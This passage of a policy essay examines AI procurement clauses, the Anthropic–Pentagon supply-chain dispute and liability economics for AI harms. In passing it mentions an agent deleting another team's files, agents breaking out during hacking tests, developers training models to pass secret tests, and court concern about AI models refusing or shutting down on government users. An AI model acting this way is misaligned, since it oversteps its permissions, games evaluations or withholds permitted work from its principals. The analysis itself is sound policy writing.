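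That vagueness raises a free-speech concern and also weakens the incentive. A developer can work towards a published error rate more easily than towards a standard that depends on an official's view of what counts as ideology. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, told Will that the final wording still left some room for officials to "force the hand of a vendor", though he considered it a better balance than the earlier drafts.

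### What suppliers must do under the final clause

The clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which an LLM is a material feature and receives or produces government data. It would cover the benefits agency's assistant. It normally would not cover a consultant's private use of a chatbot to draft a report for the agency, because the government would be buying only the report.

Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service in the federal contracts where it applies. Small private customers can rarely get a developer to accept a clause that overrides its standard terms.

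A supplier must make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the LLM to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first when users ask for facts. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Because the contract requires reasonable efforts rather than correct answers, a wrong answer about a government benefit would not by itself break it. The duty would also do little to stop an agent that answers questions correctly but deletes another team's files.

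The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that these tests apply to the system as its users receive it, and that the supplier must make its best efforts to provide the necessary tools. Testing that system is better than testing a separate copy of the model, which might lack the agency's instructions, filters and data. The June draft let the government keep its tests secret in most cases, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. However, the clause does not give agencies the staff to run the tests, and an agency that never runs any gets little from it.

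A supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. It has seven days to report a material change that weakens guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful, and must describe the change and any harm it found. Zava notes that the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so the agency may hear about it only after it has been made. If a developer weakened a filter on 1 March and the supplier noticed on 20 March, the agency might not know until 27 March. The rule also gives a careless supplier a reason not to look for changes, since it only has to report those it finds.

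**Replacement models.** Before replacing a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. Private customers' contracts seldom include this right. The term is weaker when the supplier is an integrator and another firm controls the model. The integrator then only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the replacement. The 30-day period seems realistic, since Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring one of its models on 30 November 2026.

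**Records of agents' actions.** For agents, suppliers must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, including the sources it consulted and any access by human reviewers. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The benefits agency could still learn from the summary that its assistant had opened the wrong claimant's file.

The clause's flow-down requirement covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, run or monitor an LLM for the contract and also handle government data. Nvidia had argued for such a limit, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

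Applying contract terms to firms that handle government data works well for protecting the data, but less well for making models safer. If the integrator sends claimants' questions to a developer's computers, the developer handles government data and the terms apply to it. If the integrator downloads the same model and runs it on its own machines, the developer never sees the data and the terms don't apply. Yet in both cases the developer trained the model and may be the only firm that can correct a fault cheaply. The main contractor remains responsible and must make its best efforts to vet its subcontractors, but vetting does not enable it to retrain another firm's model.

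**Open models.** Contractors don't have to pass the terms on foreign ownership and control on to the makers of a "fully open" model, who publish its design, parameters, code and data. The exception doesn't cover open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters but not the training code and data. One security argument for this distinction is that outsiders can look for deliberate flaws in published training data but have much less to inspect when they have only the parameters. But the distinction also excludes many downloadable models from the exception, regardless of how they perform in safety tests.

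**Suspension and removal.** The government can suspend use of a model at any time, without first showing that it performs badly. If it ends an order because of the supplier's failure, the supplier may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order, that is at most $500,000. If the supplier thinks there is a 2% chance of this, the expected cost is at most $10,000, which would pay for very little safety work. The supplier is likely to worry more about losing the rest of the order, and perhaps later ones.

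The cap makes the risk easier for small firms to bear. Industry groups had warned that burdensome terms would discourage companies from selling to the government, and a purchasing condition has no effect on a company that does not sell to it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, still thought parts of the final clause could discourage sellers.

The clause may not last in its present form. GSA issued it through a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its own regulation for a whole group of contracts without first amending the regulation. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment. As of early October, GSA had given no date for the rulemaking. A developer planning a costly change to its models therefore cannot be sure that the government will still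 reward the change in two years.

### Protecting government data and improving the model

Much of the clause protects the government's data. The drafts gave the government ownership of what its staff enter into the model and what the model produces, and prohibited suppliers from using either to train models. Under the final clause, suppliers must delete the data when the contract ends, along with any model versions they have retrained for the government. These terms could keep a claimant's medical history out of another customer's chatbot, but they would not make the underlying model less likely to invent a benefit rule or help a fraudster.

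Some data terms may slow safety work. Under the March draft, suppliers could not use feedback to improve their systems if it contained confidential government data. If an official reported a dangerous answer and included the conversation that produced it, the developer might have been unable to use the best evidence of the fault. The draft also reserved for the government any improvements made specifically for it. Both rules make sense for confidential work, but they prevent suppliers from using what they learn from one customer to help others.

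The terms on accuracy, testing and guardrails could help everyone if suppliers respond by changing the model that all their customers share. In the earlier example, a fix costs a developer 400,000 euros a year, but private customers will pay only 300,000 euros more for it. If a government contract worth 150,000 euros a year in profit requires the same fix, the developer can make it and still gain 50,000 euros a year, and its private customers get a safer model too.

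But the developer may be able to satisfy the government more cheaply by adding a filter to the government's version alone. If the filter costs 20,000 euros, the developer keeps 130,000 euros of the contract's profit, compared with 50,000 under the full fix. The filter makes the agency's assistant safer but doesn't change the bank's. The GSA clause leaves suppliers free to choose the filter because it applies only to the system the government receives.

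If the government published its test results, the bank could also use them when choosing a model. The March draft allowed the government to share results with the supplier to help it correct faults, but did not require publication. It also classed the tests as government data. Officials could publish the scores and keep the questions secret, which would inform other buyers without making the tests easy to prepare for.

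### Other approaches in Europe, Britain and California

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI deal more directly with how a system works. A group of public buyers, with support from the European Commission, published the current form in March 2025. A buyer can attach the clauses to its ordinary contract, which covers matters such as payment and liability. The full version is for high-risk systems and follows the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. A lighter version is for other systems.

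These clauses let a public buyer enforce safety requirements through the contract, without waiting for a regulator. For a system outside the high-risk category, the buyer can also ask for more than the Act requires. But the clauses are voluntary, so they apply only if officials include them in a contract. GSA's clause, by contrast, is mandatory for the new contracts it covers.

British guidance puts more weight on disclosure at the bidding stage. Procurement Policy Note 017, issued in February 2025, suggests questions that central government buyers can ask about a bidder's use of AI to write its bid and to provide the service. Under the note, buyers should not score the answers about writing the bid. The questions can alert officials to AI they did not know they were buying, but the note sets no safety standard for the model.

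California's 2024 guidelines for generative AI require bidders to report whether their product contains it and require the purchasing department to assess the risk before signing a contract. A department that finds a serious risk can then ask for stronger safeguards or buy something else while it still has other bidders.

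## What government purchasing has changed and where it fails

The GSA clause is too new for anyone to know whether it will lead AI developers to change the models they sell to everyone. Governments have set similar conditions for buildings, cars and computer security, and some of those conditions changed what private customers got.

### Buildings, cars and computer security

In the 2000s some California cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for energy use and other environmental qualities. The rules did not bind private developers. Simcoe and Toffel matched these cities with similar California cities that had no such rule and followed both groups until 2008 (*Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, 2014). LEED spread among private developers up to roughly twice as fast in the cities with a rule. More local architects and builders qualified as LEED professionals,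 and private LEED building also grew in neighbouring cities.

Greener cities may already have been moving toward green building, and matching them with similar cities can only partly correct for this. But the growth in local expertise suggests that the rule worked through suppliers. Once an architect had learned the standard for a city hall, using it for an office block cost little extra. Similarly, an AI developer that learns how to stop its model hiding mistakes can use the method for every customer. But the cities could name an existing standard and rely on an outside body to check each building, while an agency buying an AI assistant has nothing as settled to ask for.

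Federal car purchasing shows that even a very small buyer can matter. In 1964 Congress required the cars that the federal government bought to meet safety standards set by GSA. GSA issued 17 standards, which applied from the 1967 models and covered features such as padded dashboards and seat-belt anchorages. The government bought well under 1% of the cars sold in the United States, yet manufacturers made several of the features standard on all their 1966 models. They may instead have been responding to Ralph Nader's attack on the industry, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in late 1965, or to the prospect of the safety standards that Congress made compulsory for all new cars in 1966. The first compulsory standards drew on GSA's, so purchasing may have helped mainly by giving regulators a list of standards that manufacturers had already shown they could meet.

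GSA tried again in the 1980s, when it ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags. American carmakers sold almost no cars with airbags at the time. Ford later offered the airbag to private buyers. As before, a mandate was also coming, since a 1984 federal rule required automatic belts or airbags in new cars, phased in from the 1987 models. The order was too small to pay for the switch, but it gave Ford and the government experience with airbags on ordinary roads. An agency could do the same for AI by buying a new safeguard early and publishing how well it works.

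AI differs from cars in the cost of making two versions. A factory saves money by putting the same dashboard in every car, but an AI developer can give one customer different controls quite cheaply. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government, describes an example. Since March 2025 the military has used Claude Gov, a separate line of Anthropic's Claude models, so the government's preferences, good or bad, have affected only its own version. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

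Britain's experience with computer security is less encouraging. Since October 2014, central government has required suppliers that handle certain sensitive or personal information to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic protections such as firewalls and prompt software updates. Ten years later, only about 3% of businesses in the government's annual survey on security breaches reported following the scheme. Official figures show 92% fewer insurance claims among organisations with the protections, but careful firms are also more likely to get certified, so some of that gap would exist anyway. The requirement reached firms that wanted the contracts, but most other firms had no customer asking for the certificate. An AI integrator could meet a similar checklist for data security, but a checklist for how a model behaves would be much harder to write.

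### What AI vendors disclose to local governments

The best evidence on AI purchasing so far concerns disclosure. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, mostly state and local, asks vendors to complete a form with 23 open-ended questions about how their system works, what data it learned from and how well it performs. In practice, a vendor must submit the form to join the coalition or sell to its member agencies. In *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the forms on a three-point scale designed by the Center for Democracy & Technology.

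Vendors were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got top marks on this. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance without giving a number. No vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset, so officials could not compare products. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", and another answered the performance question by citing the time its customers saved on writing reports.

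The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry. Vendors treated them as advertisements and worried about giving information to competitors. Some officials wanted little more than a sales pitch, and one cared only about how the product would solve the problem. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete, so a vendor that admits a weakness gets no credit and may lose a sale to one that writes "high accuracy".

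Kuehnert and colleagues measured what vendors wrote, not how safe their systems were, and a vendor that discloses little may still test its product well. The vendors they interviewed were mostly small firms. Some vendors pointed to third parties when asked about their systems, as integrators often must. Even so, the findings count against rules that rely on disclosure alone, such as the questions that British and California officials put to bidders. The forms worked better as the start of a conversation. One official described a vendor that answered frankly, if imperfectly, because it knew the questions were not a trap.

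### Government's share of revenue and the $1 deals

Governments provide only a small part of the leading developers' revenue. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. That is about 0.7% of the roughly $14 billion annual rate of revenue the company reported in February 2026. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over one year, about 1.5% of the roughly $13 billion it earned in 2025. These figures exclude other agencies, other governments and sales through contractors, but the Pentagon may also spend less than the maximum. A reasonable guess is that all government customers together provide a few percent of revenue, and that share shrinks as private sales grow.

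Some integrators, by contrast, depend heavily on government sales. Palantir, which sells governments and companies software built on other firms' models, earns about half its revenue from governments. A purchasing condition therefore puts the most pressure on a firm that cannot retrain the model.

Very low prices have further weakened the financial incentive. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. The next month xAI, the developer of Grok, offered 42 cents for 18 months. Under the GSA clause's cap on removal costs, a supplier would owe at most 25 cents for a $1 product. Such prices would also undermine the scoring formula in the benefits agency's competition, which gives up to 70 points for price and 30 for safety. A $1 bid with a perfect safety score would total 63 points, while a 47-cent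 rival would get 70 for price alone.

A developer that charges an agency $1 for its AI assistant wants officials to get used to the product and the government to buy it at full price later. The agency has bargaining power because it can withhold both, and while several developers offer assistants for almost nothing, it can try them all and drop the worst. Its position weakens once staff have built their work around one assistant and the discount ends. An agency that wants safety terms should therefore negotiate them, along with the later price, before the discount begins.

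A government can also put far more of a company's revenue at risk than it spends on the company's products. Anthropic told the California court that a government ban on its products, if it took full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A high estimate helped Anthropic's case, but even $2 billion would be 20 times what the Pentagon could have paid it in a year. The sum was so large because the ban extended to companies that sell to the military.

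### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In most of the cases so far, the buyer wanted more safety than the supplier offered, but the Pentagon objected to Anthropic because it wanted fewer restrictions.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. A federal court in the Northern District of California found that these limits existed only in the contract terms, since Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a forbidden use. With the limits in place, the Pentagon cleared the company for classified work after 18 months of vetting and then signed the $200 million agreement.

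In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, arguing that current systems "are simply not reliable enough", though it accepted that such weapons might one day prove vital. On surveillance, it argued that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of anyone's life, which existing law did not foresee.

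On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply what it needs, to get Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

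As a purchasing condition, the demand led to a change of supplier but didn't change Anthropic's terms. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) calls this probably the best outcome for both sides, because each should be free to buy and sell as it likes. Hardly anyone disputes that freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the California judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier. The lawsuits were about penalties that went beyond not buying from Anthropic.

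### Two designations and two rulings

In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws with similar aims but different wording.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
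| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

**Dependable supply.** The government's argument starts from a real military need. A commander who plans an operation around an AI system has to know that it will work, and a supplier with its own views on which operations are acceptable adds a risk that it won't. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which left officials unsure whether it would perform when they needed it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*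 (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

Anthropic answered that it had no back door or kill switch. The government did not rebut evidence in California that the company could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also tested each new version before use. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that he had no objection to the operation in question. The refused requests that the government cited most came from a health agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix that problem.

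The majority was not persuaded, because the military will need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one in training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges wrote that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". Their concern is serious, because tests cannot prove that a retrained model will behave like the last one. At the May hearing, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". But this is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than the others, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

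**Retaliation.** Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for publicly criticising official policy. Much of its evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth had announced it. He listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

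Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a hearing before acting. She also found that an openly stated contract term is not sabotage, and she found no evidence in the record that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, which the law requires it to do.

The government replied that it had tolerated Anthropic's opinions for years and had acted only when the company refused a contract term. It argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the refusal caused the exclusion. It also held that Anthropic had a fair chance to contest the exclusion, although only afterwards.

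Both motives could have played a part. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, and it gives some reason for also keeping Claude out of contractors' military work. It does not explain why Hegseth barred those contractors from all business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for that order. The threat to compel supply is more ambiguous. Lin rightly thought it inconsistent with a fear of sabotage, but a government that mainly wanted Claude without the restrictions might well have made it.

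The two rulings conflict only in part. The courts plainly disagree about why the government acted, but according to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

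The supply chain risk label can affect more business than it legally covers. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government told the California court that its designation under section 3252 did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work. Yet more than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for a contract with the US drug regulator. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

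### Who decides what "trustworthy" means

The Pentagon considers a supplier trustworthy if it provides a model that will do any lawful task. Anthropic thinks trustworthiness includes refusing to sell a model for work the model cannot do reliably. Both are reasonable things to want from a supplier, and test scores cannot determine which matters more.

The majority left the choice to the buyer, writing that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). There is a good democratic argument for this, because voters can remove a president but not the managers of an AI company, who might one day refuse the government for much worse reasons than Anthropic's. But the people most at risk from mass surveillance or a misfiring weapon are neither the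 buyer nor the seller. A contract term that permits every lawful use protects them only as well as the law does, and Anthropic complained that surveillance law had fallen behind.

The ruling also affects what suppliers will say openly. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress had not aimed the 2018 law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat. A developer that wants military work now has a reason to drop its restrictions, or to leave them out of the contract and train them into the model, where they are harder for the buyer to see.

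The majority held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A broad reading of that definition could cover almost any safeguard that makes a model refuse a request. The GSA clause requires suppliers to report weakened guardrails, while the Pentagon still excludes a supplier that would not relax its guardrails. A developer that sells to both has to ask each agency which safeguards it considers a benefit and which a risk.

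## How liability changes what a firm spends on safety

Liability, unlike a purchasing condition, can affect any firm that someone can sue, including a developer whose experiments harm people who were never its customers. How much more the firm spends on safety depends on what a court can find out and how much money the firm has to lose.

### The firm's choice of care

Economists usually analyse liability with a simple model, which the economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell did much to develop. A firm spends an amount x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm H. The total cost to society is

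x + p(x)H

This cost is lowest at the level of care x\* where one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x\*)H = 1. Below that level, another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and above it, less.

In an earlier example, a $1 million safeguard cut the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%, which lowered the total yearly cost of safeguards and expected harm from $3 million to $2 million. Suppose a second safeguard would cost another $1 million and cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent only $0.5 million of expected harm, so the total cost would rise to $2.5 million. The best choice is to buy only the first safeguard and accept a 1% risk.

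Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Its costs are then x + p(x)H, the same as society's, so it buys the first safeguard and not the second.

Under negligence, a firm pays damages only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. If the court sets that standard at x\*, a firm that meets it spends x\* and pays no damages. A firm that spends a smaller amount x faces expected costs of x + p(x)H, which are at least x\* + p(x\*)H and therefore more than x\*. In the example, the firm can spend $1 million on the safeguard or expect to pay $3 million a year in damages, so it buys the safeguard, as it would under strict liability.

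### Where strict liability and negligence differ

Firms tend to sell more of a risky product under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful firm does not pay for the harm that remains. Suppose an AI assistant costs $100 a year per customer to run and $5 to make reasonably safe, and still causes outsiders an average of $15 of harm. In a competitive market, the price would be about $120 under strict liability but only $105 under negligence. Someone who values the assistant at $110 would buy it only under negligence. That customer gains $5 and outsiders lose $15, so society is $10 worse off. This matters for general-purpose AI because a tiny remaining risk per user adds up across hundreds of millions of users.

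Under strict liability, potential victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves, for instance by keeping their software up to date. Courts can reduce this problem by awarding lower damages to careless victims.

Strict liability also requires less of a court, which has to establish only who caused the harm and how large it was. In a negligence case, the court must also work out what the firm did, what else it could have done, and what that would have cost and prevented. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, a court might find it fairly easy to decide whether OpenAI should have run its existing monitors over its hacking tests, but would find it much harder to decide whether a different training method would have made the agents less likely to break out.

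A court that can't answer such questions may fall back on what other firms do. If the whole industry does too little, a negligence rule based on its customs will not make it do more. But a firm that falls just short of the standard owes the full damages, so a firm unsure where the court will set the standard may spend more than x\* to avoid liability.

### Firms that cannot pay

So far the firm could afford to pay for all the harm it caused. Suppose instead that an accident would cause $10 billion of harm and the firm has $1 billion in assets. Spending $20 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. That would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year, so society should want the firm to spend the money.

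The firm can lose only its $1 billion. Under strict liability, the spending lowers its expected payments from $10 million a year to $5 million. Under negligence, if the spending counts as due care, it removes the firm's liability and saves the full $10 million. Both savings are less than the $20 million cost, so the firm does not spend the money under either rule.

Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. A richer firm would behave differently:

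| Firm's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it spend the $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | No |
| $3 billion | $15 million | $30 million | Only under negligence |
| $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million | Yes, under both rules |

Negligence works better for the firm in the middle because meeting the standard removes all of its liability, whereas under strict liability it would still have to pay for an accident. This advantage depends on the court knowing the $20 million was worth spending.

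A judgment-proof firm has even less reason to limit the size of an accident. A safeguard that cut the harm from $10 billion to $5 billion would save the firm nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people, because the damages would also exceed any plausible insurance.

The largest technology companies could pay for a serious accident. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, enough to cover a $10 billion accident. Inability to pay is worst among young developers, small integrators, and subsidiaries that a parent company sets up to do risky work.

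### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Families have sued it, alleging that its chatbots led their children to kill or harm themselves. On 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that the company estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

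The auction gives a better idea of what the company could pay. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid for the platform worth over $32 million, and a further $20 million from Disney, mainly to license some of the company's intellectual property. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the platform bid at $24.7 million. If the court approves both sales at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, they will raise about $45 million in cash. Bankruptcy costs and any secured lenders normally come first, and people with injury claims usually share what remains with other creditors. If $20 million remained for claims of $200 million, each claimant would receive ten cents on the dollar, plus whatever insurance paid.

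The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states. Such a sale lets the buyer run the chatbots without paying for past harm, which raises the sale price and so helps creditors. But a product can then stay in use after the firm that was liable for it is gone.

Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs. Figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on the news site 404 Media, support the second explanation. The company spent $56.1 million on computing between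 January and August 2026, and in August it was losing $8–9 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. However strict the law, a firm losing money that fast may not survive long enough to pay for harm it causes today.

A firm can also pay out money to its shareholders before victims sue. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of that went to Character.AI's shareholders. The first lawsuit over a user's death came two months later. The shareholders kept their money, although the families who sued Character.AI also sued Google.

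Liability may still affect small firms. In November 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This was an expensive step for a service popular with teenagers, and the firm took it well before the bankruptcy. But it came after the deaths that led to the lawsuits, and a firm with more to lose might have acted sooner.

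### When regulation works better

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that four conditions determine when a government should rely on liability and when it should set safety rules in advance.

Liability works better if firms know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them. AI developers usually do, because they can examine their own models and records. But a government may know more about some dangers. For example, it may know better which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest for terrorists.

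**Ability to pay.** Regulation works better than liability if the harm could exceed a firm's assets. A rule could require the firm in the example to spend the $20 million, and a regulator could stop it from operating until it did.

Liability gives firms only a weak incentive to spend on safety if they can expect to avoid being sued, for example because victims don't know who harmed them.

Inspecting every firm costs money each year, even at firms that never cause an accident. Courts are expensive too, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

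Shavell found that liability tends to have the advantage on knowledge and administrative cost, and regulation on the risks that a firm can't pay for the harm or won't be sued, so a government will often want both. The balance depends on how AI is used. If a bank's assistant gives a customer wrong advice about a mortgage, the customer knows whom to sue and the bank can pay, so liability should work fairly well. The case for a safety rule is much stronger for a small developer whose model could help someone cause a $10 billion disaster, because the developer couldn't pay for the harm and might never be sued. But a regulator would have to know which rule to write, and that knowledge is scarce for new AI systems.

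Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability is a more direct answer than regulation because the main problem is that developers don't bear the risks they impose on others. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to find worthwhile safeguards itself, instead of relying on a regulator to identify them. Weil was replying to the legal scholars and policy researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had described tort law, under which victims sue for compensation, as mostly a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI.

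### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts should make the firm pay punitive damages for taking that risk, on top of compensation for the accident.

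The firm with $1 billion in assets imposes an expected cost of $100 million a year on others but expects to pay only $10 million of it. Suppose the same fault in its model also has a 20% chance each year of causing a minor accident that costs $5 million. If a court adds $450 million in punitive damages for each minor accident, which the firm could afford, the firm expects to pay another $90 million a year (20% of $450 million), making up the difference. If the $20 million safeguard halves the chance of both kinds of accident, it now saves the firm about $50 million a year, so the firm buys it.

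The calculation fails if the firm can prevent minor accidents without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose a $2 million filter stops nine out of ten minor accidents but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. The filter saves the firm $81 million a year in expected punitive damages, but society remains almost as exposed as before. To restore the firm's incentive to prevent the catastrophe, a court would have to raise the damages to $4.5 billion for each minor accident, which the firm can't pay. Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He suggests making the damages depend heavily on how strongly the two risks are correlated, so that the largest awards follow accidents that a firm can prevent only by also reducing the risk of catastrophe.

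A court would therefore need to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe that has not happened, and how closely it is related to the accident that has. One expert might put the yearly chance at 1% and another at 0.01%, which would change the right award by a factor of 100. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* calls on safety researchers to do the preparatory work for these calculations. Judges and juries would still face much the same problem that makes advance regulation difficult, but they would at least have a real accident to study, and the court could order the firm to hand over its internal records.

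US law would also have to change. Weil notes in the same post that current law generally requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the example needs 90 times. A new statute could not simply overrule that constitutional limit.

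The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises Weil's wider plan, which combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. The required coverage would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance would help when a developer lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes, but only up to the amount insured. Punitive damages seem most promising for a large developer whose models often cause minor accidents for the same reasons that they might cause a major one. They do nothing if no minor accident comes before the catastrophe.

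### Harms that lawsuits miss

If victims can prove who harmed them in only a quarter of cases, the firm expects to pay only a quarter of the expected harm, p(x)H/4, so it spends less on safety than it would if it had to pay for all of it. A court could in principle correct this by multiplying damages by four, but it would need to know how many cases never reached it.

The standard of proof can widen the gap between the harm an AI model causes and what its developer pays. Suppose fraudsters normally cheat 100 of a bank's customers a year, and a new model raises the number to 140. The chance that any given victim was cheated because of the model is 29%. Civil courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not, so no victim wins and the developer pays nothing. If the number rose to 210, the chance would be 52%. Every victim might then win, and the developer would pay for 210 frauds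 when its model had caused 110.

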